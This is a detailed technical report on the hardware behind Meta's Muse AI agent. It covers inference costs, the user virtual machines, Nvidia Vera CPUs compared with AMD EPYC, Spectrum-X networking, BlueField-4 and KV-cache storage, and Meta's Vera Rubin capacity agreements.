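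In the Lisbon search, Ember could read all the web pages and give Wonder a 2,000-token summary. Wonder would then read 12,000 tokens, including the original 10,000, and write perhaps 600. At list prices, Ember's part would cost about 10 cents without a cache and Wonder's 6 cents, compared with 65 cents if Wonder did everything with a cache. This fourfold saving is larger than most of the hardware savings Ibarra and colleagues found. Some of it would disappear if Ember misread a fare and Wonder had to repeat the search.

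The bill could also rise after Meta installs more efficient hardware. Koparkar cites data from OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, showing that agent work uses 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. In the MLPerf Endpoints sessions, the median input grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th, though few sessions lasted that long.

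If Meta halves its cost per token while the number of Muse users doubles and each agent uses three times as many tokens, the total bill triples. Meta also plans to use Wonder in Muse for work that needs more intelligence, which could raise the bill further. At list prices, a cached Lisbon search costs 2.4 times as much on Wonder as on Spark, so Wonder would have to finish in fewer than half as many steps to match Spark's cost.

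## Vera processors and the cloud computers that Muse users get

The costs worked out so far cover only the GPUs that run the Muse models. Each Muse user also gets a virtual machine, which runs on CPUs. Meta intends to deploy more of Nvidia's Vera CPUs, but neither company has said that Meta will move the virtual machines to them. The machines that users have examined run on AMD chips.

### What an agent does on a CPU

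Most ordinary software can't make good use of a GPU's parallel circuits. When a program unpacks a file or a browser lays out a page, each step depends on the one before, and the data often determines which step comes next. CPU cores handle this kind of work much better.

Suppose a user asks Muse to turn 24 monthly bank statements into a spreadsheet and keep it up to date. The model could read every statement itself. At an illustrative 5,000 tokens per statement, this would use 120,000 tokens, or 15 cents' worth at Spark's list price. The model could instead write a short program to extract the figures, which the virtual machine could run in a few seconds. If the program fails, the harness sends the error message back to the model, which corrects the code. Once the program works, the virtual machine can run it every month with hardly any GPU time.

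*From fork() to Fleet* (Bhardwaj, 2026) explains that an agent needs a safe place to run code, storage that preserves its work, and a scheduler that can restore the work wherever there is capacity. Muse's machines also come with many tools. *I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem* (James, 2026) describes 6.8 GB of files that the agent copied to a Google Drive account on request, including software for processing video and for making documents, presentations and spreadsheets.

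NVIDIA argues that faster CPUs also reduce the time GPUs spend waiting. This is only partly true for a service like Muse, because the GPUs can process other users' requests while one agent's code runs. A faster CPU would mainly shorten that one user's wait. In the Lisbon search, much of the wait comes from airline and hotel websites, so the user might not notice the difference, whereas compiling a large program would speed up more.

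### What users found in their virtual machines

Muse can run terminal commands, so users can ask the agent to inspect its own machine. According to XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026), two users each found two virtual CPUs and about 7.7 GiB (8.3 GB) of memory. One of them, Rohan Adwankar, also found about 100 GB of persistent storage. *Meta Muse runs agents on AMD EPYC Turin hosts with two cores* (Roach, 2026) identifies the host's processor as an EPYC 9D25 with 128 cores and 256 threads. Each core can run two threads, or sequences of instructions, at a time.

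| | What users saw | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | 2 virtual CPUs | Other users may share the same physical cores |
| Memory | About 7.7 GiB | Meta may not reserve all of it for one user |
| Lasting storage | About 100 GB | Meta may supply disk space only as files fill it |
| GPU | None | The models run on GPUs outside the machine |
| Host | AMD EPYC Turin, 256 threads | Other users' machines may run on different chips |

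These observations come from a few accounts, and Meta guarantees none of the figures. XenoSpectrum notes that Meta hasn't published a minimum speed or said how the machines perform at busy times or whether subscribers get larger ones. The size isn't unusual for an agent, since OpenAI's ChatGPT Work also gives users an 8 GB server (Reece, 2026, *Muse's mission*).

During a system update, Adwankar saw Meta replace the whole virtual machine and attach the lasting storage to the new one. The browser runs in a separate virtual machine. The user therefore keeps a set of files, while Meta can supply and replace the computers.

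### How Vera compares with EPYC

Nvidia sells Vera as a single chip, in servers with one or two chips, and in a liquid-cooled rack with 256. All the figures below except the rack's power come from Nvidia, which still labels them preliminary. The rack's power is 256 times the figure for one chip.

| | One Vera CPU | Vera CPU rack |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | 88 | 22,528 |
| Threads | 176 | 45,056 |
| Memory | Up to 1.5 TB | Up to 400 TB (200 TB recommended) |
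| Memory bandwidth | Up to 1.2 TB/s | Up to 300 TB/s |
| Power | 250–450 W | 64–115 kW for the CPUs alone |

On many chips, the two threads on a core compete for the same circuits. Vera divides some of these circuits between the threads, which should make each thread's speed more predictable when the chip is fully loaded.

Nvidia says Vera runs typical agent tasks, such as compiling code and running Python programs, up to 1.8 times as fast as leading x86 processors. AMD's and Intel's server chips use the x86 instruction set, while Vera uses Arm. ServeTheHome's *Normalizing NVIDIA Vera Benchmarks to AMD EPYC Turin A Framework* found a much smaller lead on SPEC CPU 2026, a standard set of test programs. Nvidia had compared Vera's speed per core with that of the 128-core EPYC 9755, whose cores run more slowly because so many share the chip's power. Vera led the 64-core EPYC 9575F, which AMD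 designed for speed per core, by 6% to 10%. Vera's scores were Nvidia's estimates from a pre-production system.

The 9755 may be the fairer comparison for Muse, because it has as many cores as the hosts Roach describes. By Nvidia's figures, the whole Vera chip is about as fast as the 9755, so each Vera core would be about 1.45 times as fast as a 9755 core (128 ÷ 88). AMD's official score for the 9755 is about 16% higher than Nvidia's estimate, and using it lowers the ratio to about 1.25. These ratios are only a rough guide to the 9D25, which may run at a different speed.

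The first independent tests came from Phoronix, a site that benchmarks Linux hardware. On average, Vera was about 11% faster than the 9575F and 55% faster than Intel's Xeon 6980P, according to HotHardware. The tests covered work that agents do, including compiling code, compressing files and querying databases, but Tom's Hardware described the selection as carefully curated. The 11% lead is also for the whole chip rather than per core, and Vera has 24 more cores than the 9575F.

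Vera's clearest advantage is memory bandwidth. Nvidia reports that Vera sustained 90% of its listed maximum in Phoronix's test. Nvidia's white paper lists 12.7 GB/s per core for Vera and 3.1 GB/s for the EPYC 9755. ServeTheHome notes that this fourfold gap looks large partly because AMD's total is spread over 128 cores. Across all cores, that works out to about 1,120 GB/s for Vera and 400 GB/s for the EPYC, a lead of 2.8 times. An agent searching a large dataset could benefit from the extra bandwidth, but one waiting for a web page would not.

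AMD prefers to compare whole racks. Its *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance* claims that AMD's 192-core EPYC 9965 delivers 2.37 times Vera's throughput in a rack limited to 100 kilowatts. AMD didn't test Vera for this comparison, but estimated its performance by multiplying results from Grace, Nvidia's previous CPU, by 1.63. According to Quartz, Nvidia cites tests by the cloud company DeepInfra in which Vera supported up to 1.6 times as many agents at once as "alternative CPUs".

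Throughput per rack probably matters more to Meta than speed per core, because Meta has to run a very large number of small virtual machines for Muse, though a user whose agent is running a long calculation benefits more from faster cores.

### How many users fit on a host

More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts by 22 October, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Suppose that 5% of them have a running virtual machine at any moment, which is 500,000 machines. Suppose also that each host has one processor and gives every virtual CPU its own thread. The number of hosts Meta needs is then:

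EPYC with 256 threads: 256 ÷ 2 = 128 machines per host, and 500,000 ÷ 128 ≈ 3,900 hosts

Vera with 176 threads: 176 ÷ 2 = 88 machines per host, and 500,000 ÷ 88 ≈ 5,700 hosts

Meta would need 45% more Vera chips than EPYC chips, although each user's machine might run about a quarter faster. The 5,700 Vera chips would fill just over 22 of Nvidia's CPU racks. At 450 watts each, they would draw about 2.6 megawatts, or about 0.3% of the gigawatt planned for Prometheus.

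The rack's recommended memory also suits machines of this size. It comes to about 780 GB per chip, and 88 machines with 8.3 GB each need 730 GB. Nvidia says the rack supports more than 22,500 environments at once, or one per core, with two threads each.

The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Invented scenario | EPYC hosts | Vera hosts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% active, one thread per virtual CPU | 3,900 | 5,700 |
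| 5% active, four virtual CPUs share each thread | 980 | 1,400 |
| 5% active, and half of these users also have a browser machine of the same size | 5,900 | 8,500 |
| Every account active | 78,000 | 114,000 |

Sharing threads makes sense because an agent's machine is often idle while it waits for the model, a website or the user. The host can give the unused time to someone else's machine. But if all the machines become busy together, each gets only a quarter of its full speed. Scheduled tasks make this more likely, since many users may ask for an email summary at 8 a.m. Meta could start some of these tasks a few minutes early to spread the load.

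Memory is harder to share. An EPYC host with 512 machines would need about 4.2 TB to give each one its full 7.7 GiB. But XenoSpectrum reports that Adwankar's machine had a way to return unused memory to the host. If the average machine used 2 GiB, all 512 would fit in 1.1 TB, about as much as 128 machines would need at their full allowance. The host would still need some spare memory, or a way to move machines elsewhere, in case many of them needed more at once.

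Browser machines increase the number of hosts. Users haven't reported how large these machines are, and the table's assumption that they are the same size as the main ones is a guess. Meta could save capacity by starting a browser only when the agent needs one.

The storage Meta needs depends on the number of accounts, since it has to keep users' files even when their machines are off. If it set aside 100 GB for each of 10 million accounts, the total would be an exabyte, or a billion gigabytes. If users fill only 5 GB on average and Meta adds space as they need it, the total falls to 50 million gigabytes, not counting backups.

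Meta has a strong reason to pack the machines tightly. Muse is mostly free, and Reece quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying the company expects to profit over time from a small fee on transactions. Until a user buys something through Muse, Meta pays for that user's machine without earning anything from it.

### What a move from x86 to Arm would require

A compiled program is a list of instructions for one kind of processor. A program for an x86 chip won't run on an Arm chip unless other software translates its instructions, which usually makes it slower. Programs in languages such as Python and JavaScript are easier to move because the processor runs an interpreter, which reads the program's text. Meta would need an Arm version of the interpreter but could run most of the programs unchanged.

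James's copy of the files indicates roughly what Meta would have to change. The right-hand column is an inference, because James doesn't discuss Arm.

| What is on the machine | What a move to Arm would require |
|---|---|
| The Ubuntu operating system | A new system image with Arm packages |
| Meta's own agent software | Meta would recompile and test it |
| Other compiled tools, such as the video program ffmpeg | Arm versions |
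| About 68 "skills" for tasks such as travel and shopping | The written instructions could stay, but compiled tools would need Arm versions |
| Apps that Muse builds for users | The source code and databases could stay, but Bun, the program that runs the code, would need an Arm version |
| Muse's notes about the user | Nothing, because they are text files |
| Programs that the agent has compiled or downloaded | New Arm copies, or translation |

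Meta could do most of this once for everyone. James found the scripts that build the system image and a list of its packages, and Meta could run much the same process with Arm packages. Nvidia says Vera runs the major versions of Linux and the common compilers. Meta also has experience with Arm, because the Grace CPUs in its Blackwell racks use it.

The hardest part would be the programs on users' own machines, which Meta can't easily test in advance because they are private and differ between accounts. If Meta attached a user's storage to an Arm machine, the files would still be there, but programs compiled for x86 would no longer start, so a monthly task that had worked for a year could stop. Other programs might start but fail occasionally, because Arm chips can reorder some memory operations that x86 chips keep in order, which exposes hidden bugs in multithreaded software.

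Muse could repair many of these programs by recompiling them or finding Arm versions to download. If a repair took 50,000 tokens of input, it would cost about 6 cents at Spark's list price, or roughly $62,500 for a million users. Failures that Muse didn't notice or couldn't fix would be a bigger problem than the cost.

Meta also couldn't move a running machine from one kind of processor to the other. It would have to shut the machine down and start a new one, as it already seems to do during updates. To reduce the risk, it could give Arm machines only to new users, but its engineers would then have to build and test every update for both kinds of processor.

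Staying with x86 would avoid all this work. AMD markets its new EPYC 9006 chips, which have up to 256 cores and 512 threads, for running agents' code. A 512-thread chip could hold 256 Muse machines at one thread per virtual CPU, which would reduce the 3,900 hosts in the example to about 1,950. Meta is already due to receive chips from this generation, code-named Venice, under a separate agreement, according to Channel Post MEA's *AMD and Meta Expanded Their Partnership*. Those chips will accompany AMD's GPUs, so they may not be available for Muse's virtual machines, but Meta will have to support them anyway.

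### Other uses Meta could have for Vera

Reinforcement learning may be a better use for Vera than users' virtual machines. When a model practises a coding task, it needs an environment with files, software and tests that check its work. A company that trains models for agents needs many of these environments. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), engineers at the Chinese technology company Tencent, write that Tencent runs millions of them a day. Meta widened its range of practice environments for Spark 1.2, so its needs are probably growing.

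Meta chooses the software in its practice environments, so it could prepare them for Arm without breaking anything that belongs to a user. Processor speed also matters more here, because training can't use an attempt until its tests have finished. If an attempt takes ten minutes, four of them on the CPU, and Vera is 1.25 times as fast, the CPU part would take 3.2 minutes and the whole attempt 9.2. The same number of environments could then complete about 9% more attempts.

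Meta could also run the browser machines on Vera and keep users' files and programs on x86. The browser machines mainly run one program, which Meta could compile for Arm and test thoroughly. Meta could also use Vera servers to prepare training data or direct requests to the GPUs. These servers would be in addition to the Vera CPUs inside its GPU racks.

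## Spectrum-X networking and BlueField-4 processors

Spectrum-X and BlueField-4 are the only products that Meta "will" deploy under the October agreement. NVIDIA says both are meant "to support network efficiency and throughput". It also lists BlueField-4 and Spectrum-6, the newest Spectrum-X switch chip, among the matching parts that make up the Vera Rubin platform. Some of the promised equipment may therefore arrive with the Vera Rubin systems that Meta only "intends" to add.

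### Links inside a rack and the network between racks

NVLink joins 72 GPUs, but a large training job uses thousands, so GPUs in different racks have to exchange data over a slower network. Each GB200 GPU at Prometheus has two network cards with a combined speed of 800 gigabits a second, according to Lee and colleagues. That is 100 GB/s in each direction. NVLink gives the same GPU 900 GB/s in each direction, nine times as much (the listed 1.8 TB/s is the total for both directions).

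The network between racks carries data in packets, small pieces that each include the destination's address. A packet usually passes through several switches and can take many possible routes between two racks. When too many packets need the same cable at once, some wait in a queue in the switch's memory, which is called congestion.

### Why an exchange takes as long as its slowest transfer

Suppose each of 1,000 GPUs sends 10 MB to another GPU. At 100 GB/s, each transfer takes 100 microseconds. If two transfers share a cable, each runs at half speed and takes 200 microseconds. The average transfer time rises by only 0.2%, but the exchange takes twice as long because the training job has to wait for the slowest transfers, just as it has to wait for a slow server. According to *MetaRoCE* (Srinivasan, Spring and colleagues, 2026), network delays also slow down answers when a model runs on several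 connected GPUs.

Delays affect a larger share of exchanges in larger clusters. If each transfer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a delay, about 10% of exchanges among 1,000 GPUs include a delayed transfer, compared with almost all exchanges among 100,000 GPUs.

### How Spectrum-X differs from ordinary Ethernet

AI clusters that use Ethernet usually rely on RoCE, a method that lets a network card write data directly into another server's memory without using either server's CPU. Standard RoCE expects packets to arrive in order. Switches therefore choose a route with a fixed calculation on the packet's addresses, which sends the whole transfer the same way. This works well for web traffic, where many small connections even out. Training produces fewer and much larger transfers, and several can land on one cable while others are empty. If eight transfers choose at random among eight routes, the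 chance that each gets its own is only 0.24%:

8! ÷ 8⁸ = 40,320 ÷ 16,777,216

Spectrum-X switches choose a route for each packet. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) explains that the switch compares the queues at its outgoing ports and picks one of the shortest. This works well only if the queue information is very recent. In a switch with 256 outgoing ports, queues were almost five times as long when that information was delayed by one microsecond as when it was delayed by a tenth of a microsecond. With a delay of 2.5 microseconds, the choice was practically random. Software is too slow for this, so Nvidia built the method into the chips.

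The network cards also spread traffic. In the version for the GB300 generation, an 800-gigabit card splits its capacity among four separate networks, called planes. The card sends each packet over the plane with the shortest queue, excluding any that are congested or broken.

Packets that take different routes can arrive out of order. The receiving card writes each packet straight to its final place in memory and puts the completion notices in order before passing them to the application, so the application doesn't have to change.

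Spreading packets doesn't help when many GPUs send data to a single GPU, because every route ends at the same cable. The senders' network cards therefore measure the round-trip time of test packets and slow down when it increases. If a switch still nearly runs out of memory, it pauses traffic from its neighbours instead of discarding packets.

MetaRoCE, Meta's own replacement for standard RoCE, also spreads packets across routes and accepts them in any order, but it lets full switches discard packets. Nvidia avoids discarding packets because lost ones are hard to distinguish from late ones. MetaRoCE solves this by numbering the packets on each route separately, so a gap in a route's numbers means that a packet is missing and the card should send it again.

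| | Standard RoCE | Spectrum-X | MetaRoCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of route | Once per transfer, by a fixed calculation | For every packet, by switches and network cards | For every packet, by network cards |
| Packets out of order | Causes problems | Normal | Normal |
| Full switch | Pauses its neighbours | Pauses its neighbours, as a last resort | Discards packets |

Pauses can spread from switch to switch and block unrelated traffic. Khashab and colleagues say they have seen no such "storms" in more than two years of running Spectrum-X. Meta hasn't made clear whether it will use Nvidia's method or MetaRoCE with the new equipment.

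### What Nvidia measured

Nvidia advertises up to 1.6 times the AI network performance of general Ethernet, and up to 95% efficiency with more than 100,000 GPUs. 张, in *AI基础设施军备竞赛加速*, repeats both figures without test conditions. Khashab and colleagues, most of whom work at Nvidia, do give conditions. They compared Spectrum-X with standard RoCE, which used fixed routes:

| Test | Standard RoCE | Spectrum-X |
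|---|---|---|
| Speed between pairs of GPUs on 64 Hopper servers, all sending at once | Median 300 gigabits a second, some pairs 25 | At least 377 for 99% of pairs |
| Exchange in which every GPU sends to every other | Up to 43 GB/s | 49.3 GB/s |
| The same kind of exchange on 16 servers, while 48 others run another one | Less than 11 GB/s | Almost no loss |
| Training step for a DeepSeek-V3 test model on 16 Blackwell servers | 735 milliseconds | 667 milliseconds |
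| The same step with heavy traffic from 16 other servers | 1,180 milliseconds | 668 milliseconds |

Spectrum-X shortened the training step by 9% when the job had the network to itself and by 43% when it shared the network. A company that gives a whole cluster to one job should therefore see a benefit closer to 9%, although a large job can also create its own competing traffic.

The planes also help with broken links. When Khashab and colleagues cut one of a server's four connections, Spectrum-X moved the traffic to the other three in under 3 milliseconds. Software took 1.08 seconds to do the same, and the transfer crashed when the server had only one connection. In a training test on 64 servers, losing a connection slowed the step by less than 5%. This could help Meta reach its target of fewer training interruptions, since some link faults would slow a job without stopping it.

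The largest cluster in these tests had 1,152 GPUs. The engineers simulated larger networks, with up to 256,000 endpoints. They report that customers run Spectrum-X on more than a million GPUs in total, but they don't compare it with another network at that scale, so their tests don't confirm the 95% figure.

Meta does not appear to have published its own comparison, and no independent measurements of Spectrum-X in Meta's clusters seem to exist. Meta's gains would probably be smaller than those in the table, because its network design for Prometheus already routes traffic according to load.

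### How Meta already uses Nvidia's switch chips

Meta designs many of its own switches and runs its own software, FBOSS, on them. It buys the main chip for each from a supplier. In October 2025, Nvidia announced that Meta would integrate Spectrum switches with FBOSS. Meta's *OCP Summit 2025* (2025) introduced the resulting switch, Minipack3N, which uses Nvidia's Spectrum-4 chip and can carry 51.2 terabits a second. It shares its design with Minipack3, which has a Broadcom chip. Meta also uses a switch from Cisco.

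The next switch, IceCube, doubles the capacity to 102.4 terabits a second, enough for 128 connections at 800 gigabits each. Sunkad and Baldonado (2026), in *OCP Summit 2026*, describe one version with Broadcom's Tomahawk 6C chip and another with Nvidia's Spectrum-6, both of which run FBOSS. They also say that Meta's new networking equipment supports Muse Wonder, Muse Spark and the Muse agent.

On 12 October, two weeks before the agreement, Dotson (2026) reported in *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs* that Meta was adopting Spectrum-6 for its next AI network, which will connect directly to Vera Rubin systems.

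Using two chip suppliers lets Meta buy Broadcom switches even for clusters full of Nvidia GPUs. It also makes Nvidia's test results harder to apply, because they depend on Nvidia's switches and network cards working together. *Nvidia opens Vera Rubin architecture to help scale AI factories* (Gibson, 2026) lists Nvidia's Spectrum-X network card as part of the companies' joint work, so Meta may use both, but the agreement doesn't specify this.

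Meta runs several kinds of network, and they handle congestion in different ways:

| Network | What it connects | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Disaggregated Scheduled Fabric | Up to 18,432 AI chips, about one data-centre building | Data waits at the entrance until there is room at the exit |
| Non-Scheduled Fabric | The largest clusters, such as Prometheus | Three layers of switches with small memories choose routes by load |
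| Flattened Planar Fabric | Larger GPU clusters | Traffic spreads over several planes |
| Backend aggregation | Clusters at different sites | A further layer of very large switches joins their networks |

Meta's *Disaggregated Scheduled Fabric* (2025) presents that design as a way to exceed the size limit of a single large switch. The Flattened Planar Fabric, which Meta introduced in October 2026, is the closest of the four to Spectrum-X's layout.

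### What BlueField-4 does

BlueField-4, the processor on a server's network connection, combines an 800-gigabit-per-second link with a 64-core CPU and dedicated circuits for tasks such as encryption. It can direct network traffic, handle storage requests and apply security rules, all of which would otherwise take time on the server's main CPU. If one CPU core could encrypt 5 GB of data a second, encrypting data at the link's full speed of 100 GB/s would occupy 20 of a Vera CPU's 88 cores, while BlueField-4 can do it without using any of them.

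This ordinary work is enough to explain why Meta would want BlueField-4 for "network efficiency and throughput". Nvidia also promotes the processor for storing KV caches, in a system it sells as CMX, and this use could matter more to Muse.

### Moving a KV cache out of the GPU and back

NVIDIA describes a series of places to keep a KV cache, each slower than the one before:

| Location | Access time | Use |
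|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Nanoseconds | Text the model is working on now |
| CPU memory | 10–100 nanoseconds | Caches on their way in or out |
| Flash drives in the server or rack | Microseconds | Caches the model will soon need again |
| CMX flash storage | Not given | Caches that many servers can share |
| General network storage | Milliseconds | Old conversations, logs and files |

NAND Research's *Improving Inference with NVIDIA’s ‘CMX’ Inference Context Memory Storage Platform* also places CMX between a server's local storage and shared network storage. BlueField-4 processors manage the flash drives, and Spectrum-X connects them to the GPUs.

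In the Lisbon search, Muse might find a hotel and ask the user to approve it. If the user doesn't reply, the serving software could move the cache from GPU memory to CPU memory and later to CMX, keeping a record of which text the cache belongs to. When the user replies an hour later, the software would copy the cache back to a GPU before the model starts to write. This could be a different GPU from the one that made the cache, because every server in the group can reach the same storage.

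CMX can be simpler than ordinary storage because the GPUs can rebuild a lost cache from the text, so Meta wouldn't need backup copies. NVIDIA claims up to five times as many tokens a second and five times the power efficiency of traditional storage, but doesn't give the model, hardware or workload behind either figure.

### When fetching a cache beats recomputing it

Near the end of the Lisbon search, the history is about 92,000 tokens long and, in the earlier example, its cache takes up 5 GB. At 200,000 tokens a second, a Rubin GPU would need about 0.46 seconds to recompute it. Fetching 5 GB at 100 GB/s takes 0.05 seconds. The two methods take equally long when the storage delivers:

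5 GB ÷ 0.46 seconds ≈ 11 GB/s

A busy storage system could fall below that speed. One BlueField-4 can transfer at most 100 GB/s, so if 20 GPUs fetched caches through it at once, each would get 5 GB/s and wait a second. Recomputing would then be faster for the user. Meta might still prefer to fetch the cache, because the GPU can serve other users in the meantime.

Fetching the cache is rarely worthwhile for short texts. If it takes 5 milliseconds to find a cache and start the transfer, recomputing is faster for anything under about 1,100 tokens, even at the full 100 GB/s. This estimate understates the advantage of fetching for very long texts. A cache grows in proportion to the text, but the work of recomputing it grows faster because the model compares each token with those before it.

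Storage costs limit how long a cache is worth keeping. Recomputing the Lisbon history costs about 0.046 cents at the $3.57 an hour estimated earlier for a Rubin GPU. Keeping 5 GB costs about 0.055 cents a day, assuming flash storage costs $0.20 per gigabyte and lasts five years. If Meta reused a cache once, storing it would save money only if the user came back within about 20 hours. CMX is therefore more useful for pauses of minutes or hours than for conversations that a user may never reopen.

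### What this could mean for Muse

NVIDIA doesn't mention KV caches in the October release, and neither company has said that Meta will use CMX. The idea that BlueField-4 will hold Muse's caches is an inference from what the product can do and how the agent works.

Muse could use the extra storage. A Vera Rubin rack has 20.7 TB of GPU memory, enough for about 4,100 caches of 5 GB if the model itself took up no room. NVIDIA says CMX provides petabytes for each group of racks, and one petabyte could hold 200,000 such caches. If 500,000 people each had a task in progress, as in the earlier example, their caches would need 2.5 petabytes, or somewhat less if they shared one cache of the instructions common to all.

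Muse's notes about a user are text files, which any model can read. Stored KV caches wouldn't replace these notes, although NVIDIA calls the KV cache an agent's "long-term memory". A cache works only with the model that made it and only after exactly the same earlier text, so the old caches would be useless if Meta moved a user from Spark to Wonder.

Storing caches for longer would also raise a privacy concern. A user's files stay on a separate virtual machine, but a cache made from an email contains information about that email. If the cache stayed in shared storage for hours, Meta would have to keep it separate from other users' caches and delete it on time. BlueField-4's encryption could help protect the stored data, but Meta would still have to decide which software may read it.

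## How much Vera Rubin capacity Meta is adding, and what else Muse could run on

Meta's February 2026 agreement with Nvidia is the best guide to how many Vera Rubin systems Meta will add, because it came with a rough number and the October agreement did not. Meta has also rented Vera Rubin capacity from other companies and agreed to buy chips from Nvidia's competitors, so the October agreement covers only part of what Muse could run on.

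### What February's agreement contained and what October adds

Meta's statement on the February agreement described a "multi-year strategic partnership" covering several generations of hardware for AI training, inference and its core business, but gave no quantities. SiliconANGLE's *Meta agrees to buy millions more AI chips from Nvidia* (2026) reported that Meta would buy millions of Vera Rubin GPUs and a similar number of Grace CPUs. Nvidia's announcement that day gave "millions" as the combined total for Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, so the number of Rubin GPUs could be much smaller.

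| | February 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | "Millions", Blackwell and Rubin together | More Vera Rubin, no number |
| Vera CPUs | Possible large-scale use in 2027 | Meta "intends to expand" their use |
| Spectrum-X | Already adopted across Meta's infrastructure | Meta "will also deploy" it |
| BlueField-4 | Not in Meta's statement | Meta "will also deploy" it |
| Joint work on models | Meta's core workloads | Muse, by name |

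The October agreement therefore adds BlueField-4, Nvidia's investment, the security tools under consideration and a focus on Muse. It may not add many GPUs. Meta "intends to expand" its deployment, but that will happen anyway as it receives the rest of the millions of chips it has already ordered. Neither company has said whether the October systems are in addition to the February order.

Nvidia publishes quantities for some customers, but the October announcement gives no comparable figure for Meta. For example, Nvidia announced that Thinking Machines Lab, a much smaller AI company, would deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, with a target of early 2027. Based on Nvidia's figure of 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt data centre, one gigawatt is about 400,000 GPUs, or 5,600 racks.

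### How large "millions" would be

The smallest number that "millions" can mean is two million. If all of them were Rubin GPUs, they would fill about 27,800 racks and need five gigawatts:

2,000,000 × 2.5 kW = 5,000,000 kW

Owning and running one Rubin GPU for five years costs about $156,000 at the estimated $3.57 an hour. Two million would cost $313 billion over that period, or about $63 billion a year. If the number of chips is right, SiliconANGLE's estimate that the February deal was "likely to be worth billions of dollars" is far too low.

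Around the time of a rental agreement in April, Quartz gave Meta's capital budget for 2026 as $115 billion to $135 billion. The range has since risen to $135 billion to $145 billion. That pays for land, buildings, networks and all kinds of servers, including those used to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Meta doesn't publish how much of it goes to Muse.

Even with a budget this large, Meta could hardly install two million Rubin GPUs in one year. The February agreement makes more sense as a supply plan for several years, and the word "expand" in October probably refers to a step within that plan or a modest addition to it.

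Some of the later machines may also differ from the racks Nvidia sells now, because a Meta order for "Vera Rubin" could include the Ultra version. Nvidia plans to release Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and its successor, Feynman, in 2028 (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*).

### Where the systems could go

Meta expects Vera Rubin soon at Prometheus, which is the most likely site for the first racks in Meta's own buildings. For the planned million GPUs, Blackwell racks alone would need 1.7 to 1.9 gigawatts, and with Rubin GPUs the whole data centre would need about 2.5 gigawatts. Prometheus will therefore have to grow well beyond one gigawatt to hold a million GPUs, whichever generation supplies the remaining ones.

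Mark Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that Hyperion, Meta's larger project in Louisiana, would be able to grow to five gigawatts over several years, which is enough to power two million Rubin GPUs. That plan is more than a year old, and Meta will probably fill the site in stages, using whatever chips are current at the time. Hyperion's planned size is therefore a better guide to Meta's needs late in the decade than to Muse's capacity in 2027.

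Meta can get some Vera Rubin systems sooner by renting them. CoreWeave agreed in April to provide Meta with cloud capacity for about $21 billion to scale its inference. The capacity will be spread over several sites and include some of the first Vera Rubin deployments.

A month earlier, Meta had signed a similar agreement with Nebius, a Dutch company that also rents out AI computers. Nebius will reserve $12 billion of capacity for Meta, and Meta has committed to buy up to $15 billion more from capacity that Nebius is building for other customers, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend Up to $27 Billion on Nebius AI Infrastructure* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta commits up to $27 billion to Nebius* (2026) reports that the reserved part will be one of the first large Vera Rubin deployments.

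| Rented capacity | Value | Period | Most Rubin GPUs it could pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | About $21 billion | Until December 2032 | About 112,000 for six years |
| Nebius, reserved for Meta | $12 billion | From early 2027 | About 77,000 for five years |
| Nebius, additional | Up to $15 billion | Same five-year agreement | Depends on how much Meta buys |

The last column is a rough calculation that divides the value by $3.57 an hour, assuming that all the GPUs are Rubin and the owners make no profit. At a hypothetical price of $5 an hour, the two numbers fall to about 80,000 and 55,000. At either price, the rented GPUs would be a useful addition to Prometheus but far fewer than the million planned there.

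The companies don't name Muse in either rental agreement. CoreWeave's agreement fits Muse better because it is for inference, and Meta signed it the day after releasing Muse Spark or very soon after that. But Meta could use the rented GPUs for its other AI services and run Muse in its own data centers.

### Whether Meta already has Vera Rubin racks running

*Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026), on Nvidia's November results, lists Vera Rubin racks in operation at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. Meta is not on the list, and Nvidia gave no shipment count.

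Two of the five companies, CoreWeave and Nebius, have agreed to supply Meta with Vera Rubin capacity. Part of Meta's capacity at CoreWeave was due to be among the first deployments, so Meta could already be using racks there. The capacity reserved for Meta at Nebius isn't due until 2027, so the racks running there in November were more likely for someone else. There seem to be no reports of a working Vera Rubin rack in Meta's own data centres by early December.

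Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, who spoke for the company in both the February and October announcements, resigned on 12 November after what Nvidia's board called personal behaviour inconsistent with its code of conduct. Colette Kress, the finance chief and interim chief executive, told investors that customers and suppliers fully supported the company and that its supply agreements run to the end of the decade. Nvidia also raised its growth forecast, which it probably would not have done if a customer of Meta's size had begun to withdraw. But Meta's October plans are mostly intentions, and Nvidia's new leadership may want to renegotiate them.

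### What could delay installation

A rack needs chips, liquid cooling, a building with power and time for testing. A shortage of any one leaves the others idle.

Chip supply was the obvious limit when Nvidia had only begun to ship. By November, Shilov reported, Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion, so it has reserved a lot of future production. Shilov also wrote that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the next financial year. Meta may have fixed its prices in February, but if it hasn't, late racks could also cost more.

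Nebius, one of Meta's suppliers, reported in November that some of its data centres were late, according to Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026). The German article *Bauverzug* (2026) attributes the delays to missing grid connections and says that part of the capacity planned for 2026 will slip into 2027. It isn't clear that this affects Meta, whose reserved capacity was never due before 2027. But the late sites will need equipment and engineers at about the time Nebius has to start work for Meta.

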